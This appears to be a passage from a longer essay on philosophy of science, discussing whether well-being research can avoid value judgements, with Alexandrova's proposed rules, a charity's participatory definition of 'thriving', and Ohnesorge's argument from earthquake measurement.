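In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the American philosopher Ernest Nagel argued that scientists could use evaluative words without making value judgements. A vet who calls a dog anaemic may mean that it is in a poor state, which Nagel called appraising it. She may instead mean only that its blood meets the agreed definition of anaemia, which he called characterising it. Nagel admitted that people often do both at once but thought a scientist could in principle stick to characterising.

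The natural way to do this is to begin with "if". Alexandrova takes an example from Gruber, a psychologist who concluded that happiness is not always conducive to well-being because positive emotions can damage people's problem solving, social bonds and mental health. Gruber could have written, "If well-being is good functioning across many domains and over a whole life, then happiness can impede it." She could assert this without believing that well-being is good functioning. John Stuart Mill similarly advised scientists, in his *System of Logic*, to show which means achieve an end and leave others to judge whether the end is worth pursuing.

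But Gruber would still have to decide what to put after "if". Alexandrova considers three ways a follower of Nagel might avoid making a value judgement here, and rejects them all.

Gruber could use the ordinary meaning of "well-being" in the community she studies, and report that happiness can impede "what our community calls well-being". Alexandrova objects that people disagree even within one community, and that any method of settling their disagreement is itself based on values. A follower of Nagel could reply that Gruber need not settle it, and could report, for example, that 60 percent of the people she asked use the word one way and 40 percent another. That would be factual, but she would then have two findings about well-being instead of one, and she would have had to decide whose usage to count.

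The researcher could instead report what follows from each definition. Psychologists have three (pleasant feeling, life satisfaction and flourishing), so she could write a conditional claim for each. Alexandrova asks why the researcher should stop at those three, since people have also believed that well-being is knowledge of God, or a meditative state. Nobody can study every definition people have held, and leaving some out as implausible is a value judgement.

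This objection shows less than it seems to. Researchers in every field choose some questions over others, and Nagel thought it nearly a truism that students of human affairs attend only to selected parts of the world. A botanist may study roses because she finds them beautiful, but what she reports about their roots is still factual. Likewise, Gruber could choose her three definitions for moral reasons without making her three conditional claims any less factual. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, describes a similar position, in which moral reasons guide the choice of a definition but the defined word is purely descriptive. He points out that on Alexandrova's account a mixed claim need not have evaluative content, since she says only that value judgements go into defining its terms. However, this position assumes that scientists finish choosing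 their concepts before they start weighing evidence, and Lewens uses a case from conservation biology to suggest that in some sciences they don't.

The third proposal is a division of labour, in which philosophers or elected politicians choose the definition and scientists investigate the facts. Alexandrova objects that scientists still have to make value judgements long after a study has begun. Researchers who think well-being is authentic happiness must decide which happiness is authentic. Economists who think well-being is getting what one wants must separate "clean" preferences from ones that don't deserve to count. Those who study children must distinguish healthy parental involvement from unhealthy. An ethicist could join the laboratory and rule on each question, but Alexandrova thinks this would waste what scientists have learned about values from studying facts. Developmental psychologists,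 for example, believe that a secure bond with a carer is crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happened to orphans who grew up in institutions.

Holroyd, in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, replies that a conditional conclusion doesn't silence anyone. The psychologists can defend their definition at length elsewhere in the article, and only have to keep that defence out of the finding itself. Holroyd gives the example of an economist who lets people say which social class they belong to, and finds that class is strongly correlated with how much they save over their lives. If she reports only that class and saving are correlated, a colleague who defines class by occupation may rely on her result for a claim it doesn't support. If she writes "if class is the class people say they belong to", he is less likely to make this mistake, and may be curious enough to try the other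 definition. If occupation turned out to be more closely related to saving, that would suggest that the explanation has to do with people's jobs.

Others have objected that the "ifs" would never end. A sociologist who studies whether religious people have more friends must say what she means by "religious" and "friend", and her definitions will contain other disputed words. Holroyd answers that she needs to define only the main terms of her conclusion, and only where people disagree about them. Defining those terms is worthwhile even if other disputed words remain undefined.

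Holroyd agrees with Alexandrova, against Nagel, that a science made up of conditional claims would still depend on values, because somebody has to choose which conditionals to test. Uwe Peters has defended Nagel by arguing that this choice comes before science begins, whoever makes it. Holroyd finds this separation artificial, since in practice scientists make the choice, and choosing what to test is part of their work.

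The driver who has lost his job cares less about whether the choice belongs to "science" than about who makes it. Nagel's proposal protects him from one kind of trick, because a council that writes "if benefit means shorter waiting times" can't pretend to have shown more than that. But the council also has to decide whether to buy the buses, which means dropping the "if" and acting on some view of what benefits the town.

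### Two dangers and three rules

Alexandrova thinks scientists should keep making mixed claims but guard against two dangers, the first of which she calls imposition. Researchers impose values when they define well-being in a way that the people they study have good reason to reject. For example, Kahneman and other economists and psychologists have recommended measuring a nation's well-being by the average balance of its people's pleasant and unpleasant feelings. A citizen might object that a nation is not doing well unless its people are also kind, trust one another and treat one another justly.

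The second danger is inattention, or failing to notice that one has made a value judgement. Alexandrova heard of a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Economists who do this analysis often value things by what people are willing to pay for them. This gives little weight to the needs of people with little money, such as the parents who couldn't afford tins of infant formula. The economist may have had a good reply to that objection, but someone who thinks the method is true by definition won't see that a reply is needed.

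She thinks more variety and criticism would not be enough to prevent this. Well-being research already has many rival definitions, yet researchers still often choose a measure because it is easy to use, has good statistical properties or is customary in their field. She therefore proposes three rules.

The first rule is to state the value judgement. Sometimes one sentence is enough, such as "In this study we assume that well-being consists in a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions." This is close to what Holroyd wants, so he and Alexandrova disagree less than the title of his article suggests. Other cases take more work. Researchers often measure children's well-being with an index of statistics such as infant mortality, vaccination and school attendance. They treat these statistics as signs of well-being, not as well-being itself, but rarely say what they think well-being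 is. Alexandrova asks them to give at least an outline of it, and to admit that people who prefer another measure may disagree with them about values and not just about convenience.

The second rule is to check whether the finding is robust, meaning that it holds under each of the disputed definitions. A good measure of child well-being picks out conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people. Hedonists, believers in life satisfaction and followers of Aristotle can all accept such a measure without settling their argument first.

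Alexandrova's example of a finding that fails this check is Kahneman and Deaton's result on income, which differed for feelings and life evaluations. The later dispute over that result shows that a poor questionnaire can make a finding appear to depend on a definition when it does not.

Alexandrova's objection to Nagel also applies to the second rule. Researchers can't check a finding against every definition, so someone must draw up a list. Her own list consists of the main theories that people in Western societies now take seriously. This is reasonable for a study of British schoolchildren, but a monk who thinks that well-being is knowledge of God could object that he had no say in the list.

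If a finding is not robust, researchers should follow the third rule and consult the people concerned. Alexandrova's example is "What matters to you?", an inquiry that the UK Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. The office published a proposed set of measures of national well-being and asked the public whether the set was complete, whether each part covered the right things, and whether the balance between objective and subjective measures was about right. People answered through an online questionnaire, which the office advertised on its website, in letters and at public events.

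The resulting measure includes happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, along with objective indicators such as life expectancy and educational achievement. The experts had been arguing about which of these mattered, so the statisticians included as many as was practical. Alexandrova accepts that the measure has problems but considers the consultation an honest effort to gather different views.

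Even people who agree to put everything on the list may disagree about whether the nation is doing better if life satisfaction rises in a year when educational achievement falls. The statisticians could publish both figures without ranking them, but a minister with money for either schools or mental health clinics would have to choose. An open questionnaire is also a weak way to find out what a whole country thinks, because people who have time for surveys are more likely to answer.

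Alexandrova's proposal is more demanding. She borrows from deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of the public gives its opinions on a question before and after reading expert briefings and discussing it in small groups with a trained moderator. Her version would bring together scholars with different approaches to well-being, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use the results, and a sample of the people those officials' decisions will affect. They would hear the arguments for each definition and try to agree on one.

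Alexandrova claims that people have more reason to trust a measure of well-being if they, or others like them, had a real chance to object to it. She doesn't assume that well-being is whatever a group of citizens says it is, because the group can be wrong, as a majority can be wrong about slavery. She admits that these exercises are expensive and may not work, and that much depends on details such as how many scientists take part and how the group reaches a decision. But she thinks it would be wrong not to try.

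### Defining "thriving" with a charity

Alexandrova later tried it herself. She and Fabian start from the fact that well-being is a thick concept, and they sort the ways of handling such concepts into three strategies.

| Strategy | Who makes the value judgement | Where it may be suitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn the word into a technical term | Nobody, because the word no longer praises anything | Theoretical work far from any application |
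| Let researchers judge | The researchers, or their discipline | Findings that hold on any definition |
| Use a legitimate political process | Everyone with a stake in the research | Research close to law or policy |

They prefer to settle definitions for policy research through the political process because officials may use those definitions to change people's lives. Some economists, for example, have identified mental illness as the strongest influence on life satisfaction in Britain and have urged the government to provide more cognitive behavioural therapy. If officials then made the therapy a condition of receiving unemployment benefit, a claimant might enter treatment partly because researchers had equated well-being with life satisfaction. He would have good reason to want a say in that definition.

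Some of the same economists answer that life satisfaction is a democratic measure, since it lets people judge their lives by whatever they think important. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that people fill in their own scores but did not help design the questionnaire. They say nobody asked those people whether life satisfaction fairly represents their well-being, or whether a ten-step scale can express what they think.

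Alexandrova and Fabian worked with Turn2us, a British charity that gives emergency grants to people in financial trouble, helps them claim welfare benefits and campaigns against poverty. The charity wanted to know what "thriving" means for someone short of money, and how to tell whether its own work was helping people to thrive. They went about it in five stages:

1. The charity sent a survey to people who used its services, asking what thriving meant to them and what others misunderstood about it. It received 1,550 responses.
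2. A working group gave equal representation to people who had gone through sudden financial insecurity, employees of the charity, and academics. Each member interviewed at least one person from each of the other two groups, and they completed 23 interviews in all.
3. The academics picked out themes from the interviews and suggested how to organise them. The whole group then debated these suggestions and agreed on a preliminary theory.
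4. After the charity's directors had commented, 12 more people with experience of financial hardship examined the theory at a workshop. Most of their suggestions were about its wording and presentation.
5. The charity sent the finished version to its newsletter readers for their endorsement.

The project paid participants the equivalent of the London living wage and planned to credit them as co-authors. A written agreement was meant to stop anyone, including professors, from dominating the discussion.

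The group agreed on what thriving under financial insecurity is and drafted some questions that might reveal it, but did not produce a fully validated scale. The charity's staff also concluded that no single measure would suit all its activities. They had already found academic questionnaires unsuitable. Long surveys about people's capabilities (what they are able to do and be) were too much to ask of someone desperately seeking help, and questions about subjective well-being hardly registered the changes from the charity's help.

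An academic working alone might not have thought of the first of these problems. The second is harder to interpret. If a woman's life satisfaction is the same after she receives an emergency grant, the question may not be sensitive enough to detect an improvement, or the grant may not have made her more satisfied. A charity that wants to show it is effective has a reason to prefer the first explanation. The clients and academics in the working group could check that preference, which is an argument for including all three groups instead of letting the charity choose alone.

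Alexandrova and Fabian present the project as evidence that such a process is possible. They concede that it may not suit national statistics, where the people affected are too many and too different for a small group to speak for them, and they warn that an organisation can use participation as public relations. They also accept that a measure designed this way may be technically weaker. When psychologists validate a quality-of-life questionnaire for patients, they sometimes drop a question about an ability that patients consider crucial, because the answers have the wrong statistical properties. Alexandrova and Fabian don't think statistical properties should always decide whether a question stays.

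### Earthquakes

Philosophers who want the public to help define measures disagree about whom to include. The Turn2us project mainly included the people who would use the measure or answer its questions. Andrew Schroeder argues for using the values of the whole democratic public, because people may stop trusting scientists who adapt their choices to particular groups. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, thinks both sides rely on the untested assumption that scientists could build a genuinely quantitative measure in many different ways, to suit the values of different groups.

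Ohnesorge calls a measure genuinely quantitative when equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. On a thermometer, the step from 5 to 10 degrees is as large as the step from 10 to 15. Nobody has shown this for a questionnaire about happiness. Physicists often needed decades or centuries to develop such a scale, and the evidence left them little freedom in how to do it. If the evidence allows only one way to build a scale, researchers can't let the public choose how to build it.

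His example is the size of earthquakes. Seismologists first measured this by intensity, meaning how violently the ground moved in a particular place and what happened there. The ten levels of the Rossi–Forel scale were defined by signs ranging from instrument readings to "general panic" and a "great disaster". The scale recorded what residents of earthquake zones cared about, and they helped to apply it by reporting what they had seen and felt. Seismologists used these reports to draw maps, which helped them locate faults and work out where people should build differently or not at all.

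But intensity was not a quantity, because nothing showed that the step from level 3 to level 5 was as large as the step from 5 to 7. The signs didn't even rise together, so the same place could have different levels depending on whether one looked at the instruments, the damage to buildings or the behaviour of the crowd.

In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale that gave each earthquake a single number, its magnitude:

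*M* = log₁₀(*A* ÷ *A*₀)

*A* is the largest swing a seismograph records at a given distance from the earthquake, and *A*₀ is the swing a standard small shock would produce at the same distance. If the recorded swing is 1,000 times the standard one, the magnitude is 3, and each further tenfold increase adds 1. Richter's scale at first covered only Southern California. He and Beno Gutenberg then extended it to the rest of the world.

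Seismologists hoped that magnitude reflected the energy an earthquake released. Keiiti Aki later connected the record more directly to what happens underground, using a quantity called the moment:

moment = area of the fault that slips × distance it slips × rigidity of the rock

If twice the area of a fault slips the same distance in equally rigid rock, the seismic moment doubles. Seismologists can measure the moment consistently with different instruments and in different regions, and they have used it to discover details of the Earth's interior.

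The seismologists had their quantity, but "earthquake size" now described the slipping of rock at the source instead of what residents had meant by it, the shaking of a particular street. One number for a whole earthquake is little help to someone who wants to know which streets are dangerous. Ohnesorge notes that seismologists this century had to revive intensity scales, which are based on people's own reports, to make progress in reducing the danger.

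He draws a dilemma from this history:

1. Scientists should align the value-laden choices in a quantitative measure with the values of the people who have a stake in it.
2. To turn something into a quantity, scientists have to change the definition and scope of the concept they started with.
3. Frequently, the new concept cannot serve the values that the old one served.
4. So, frequently, scientists should not turn things into quantities.

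Ohnesorge argues, without recommending the conclusion, that anyone who wants to avoid it must give up a premise. He thinks the history of seismology supports the second and third, which leaves the first to give up. Alexandrova, Fabian and Schroeder all defend that premise in some form.

One case can show that the conflict sometimes happens, but not that it happens often. Seismologists had studied intensity for about a century without turning it into a quantity, which is some evidence that they had to measure something else instead. Ohnesorge can also fairly ask his opponents for a counterexample, a measure that the public shaped and that passed the tests a thermometer passes. The Turn2us project isn't one, since it hasn't yet produced a validated scale. Leaving the public out may have helped seismologists, but researchers who defined well-being without consulting anybody haven't yet produced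 a counterpart to the thermometer either.

The comparison is also imperfect because "size" is not a value term. Ohnesorge calls a choice value-laden if the evidence doesn't force it and it has morally significant consequences. By this standard, even a rule for assigning carbon emissions to countries is value-laden. When seismologists changed the meaning of "size", residents could still talk about damage and danger, and ask somebody to measure them. If psychologists changed the meaning of "happiness" as much, they could lose their reason for measuring it.

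The history of seismology can also be read more hopefully, since seismologists now use both moment and intensity. A resident has reason to object if her city plans its buildings by moment alone, but not to research on moment, which may eventually help explain why the ground shakes as it does. The remedy is to keep two measures under two names, as Bridgman would have advised, though someone still has to pay for both, and intensity was neglected for decades.

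Alexandrova and Fabian, writing before Ohnesorge, had left room for another response to the dilemma, because they never insisted on a quantity. They allow that true well-being may not be quantifiable, and that a group that sets out to design a measure may end up with a compromise or no measure at all. Turn2us likewise wanted numbers for some of its activities and other kinds of assessment for the rest. Someone who takes this view can accept the dilemma's conclusion, but without a quantity, a ministry can't say whether job training raises well-being by twice as much as a cash payment that costs the same.

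Ohnesorge doesn't want scientists to ignore the public either, and says they shouldn't copy twentieth-century seismology. He would like a standard that lets researchers depart from people's values while designing a scale, as long as the scale serves people's interests in the medium or long term. He has not yet worked out this standard. Residents of an earthquake zone would presumably want it to specify how long the medium term is and who decides whether the scale has served their interests.

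### An honest report of the shorter week

The firm that gave its office staff a shorter week might want to announce that the change made them happier and more productive. Both are mixed claims if the firm uses "productive" as praise, so it should first say what it means by each word.

Next it should check which claims hold on every measure. "More productive" and "happier" do not. But the staff were at least as happy as before on both of the firm's measures of happiness, mood and life satisfaction, so nobody has to choose between the two to accept that more cautious claim.

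A report that followed the first two rules might read:

> The firm chose half of its office teams at random and moved them from a 40-hour to a 32-hour week for six months. Compared with the other office teams, their productivity rose 10 percent if it means output per hour, but fell 12 percent if it means weekly output per worker. The quality of their work did not change. They reported better moods and the same satisfaction with their lives. The firm did not ask about purpose, autonomy or relationships, so it cannot say whether the staff were flourishing. Warehouse staff were not in the trial, and they have worked eight hours a week more than office staff since the firm extended the shorter week to the whole office. The trial did not test whether this is fair, and people at the firm disagree about it. Managers chose the trial's measures without consulting the staff.

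According to the last sentence of the report, the firm has not followed the third rule. It can no longer do so properly for this trial, because everyone has seen the results and knows which measure favours their side.

If the firm tries the shorter week in the warehouse, it can do better by first bringing together warehouse staff, office staff, managers and someone who knows the research on well-being, and asking them what to measure. The warehouse workers might want to count injuries and sore backs, which office staff might not think of. The group might also agree on how many late orders would be too many. If the director and the warehouse workers still disagreed about what fairness requires, the firm could print both opinions in its next report, with the reasons for each.
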